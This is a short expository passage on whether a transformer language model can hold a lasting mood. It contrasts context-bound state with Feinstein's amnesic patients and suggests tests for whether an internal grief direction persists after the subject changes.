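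An ordinary transformer has nowhere to keep such a state, because its weights are fixed and it works only from the text in front of it. If researchers delete the story about the widow and everything the model wrote in response, the model is as it was before. While the story remains in the text, a gloomy answer to a later question about the weather could come from attending to the story again rather than from a lasting mood. To look for something closer to a mood, researchers could check whether the direction for grief stays active after the subject changes, whether it affects unrelated judgements, and whether both effects persist when attention to the story is blocked. Even then, the state could survive only through what the model had computed or written since, whereas Feinstein's patients remained sad without being able to look back at anything.
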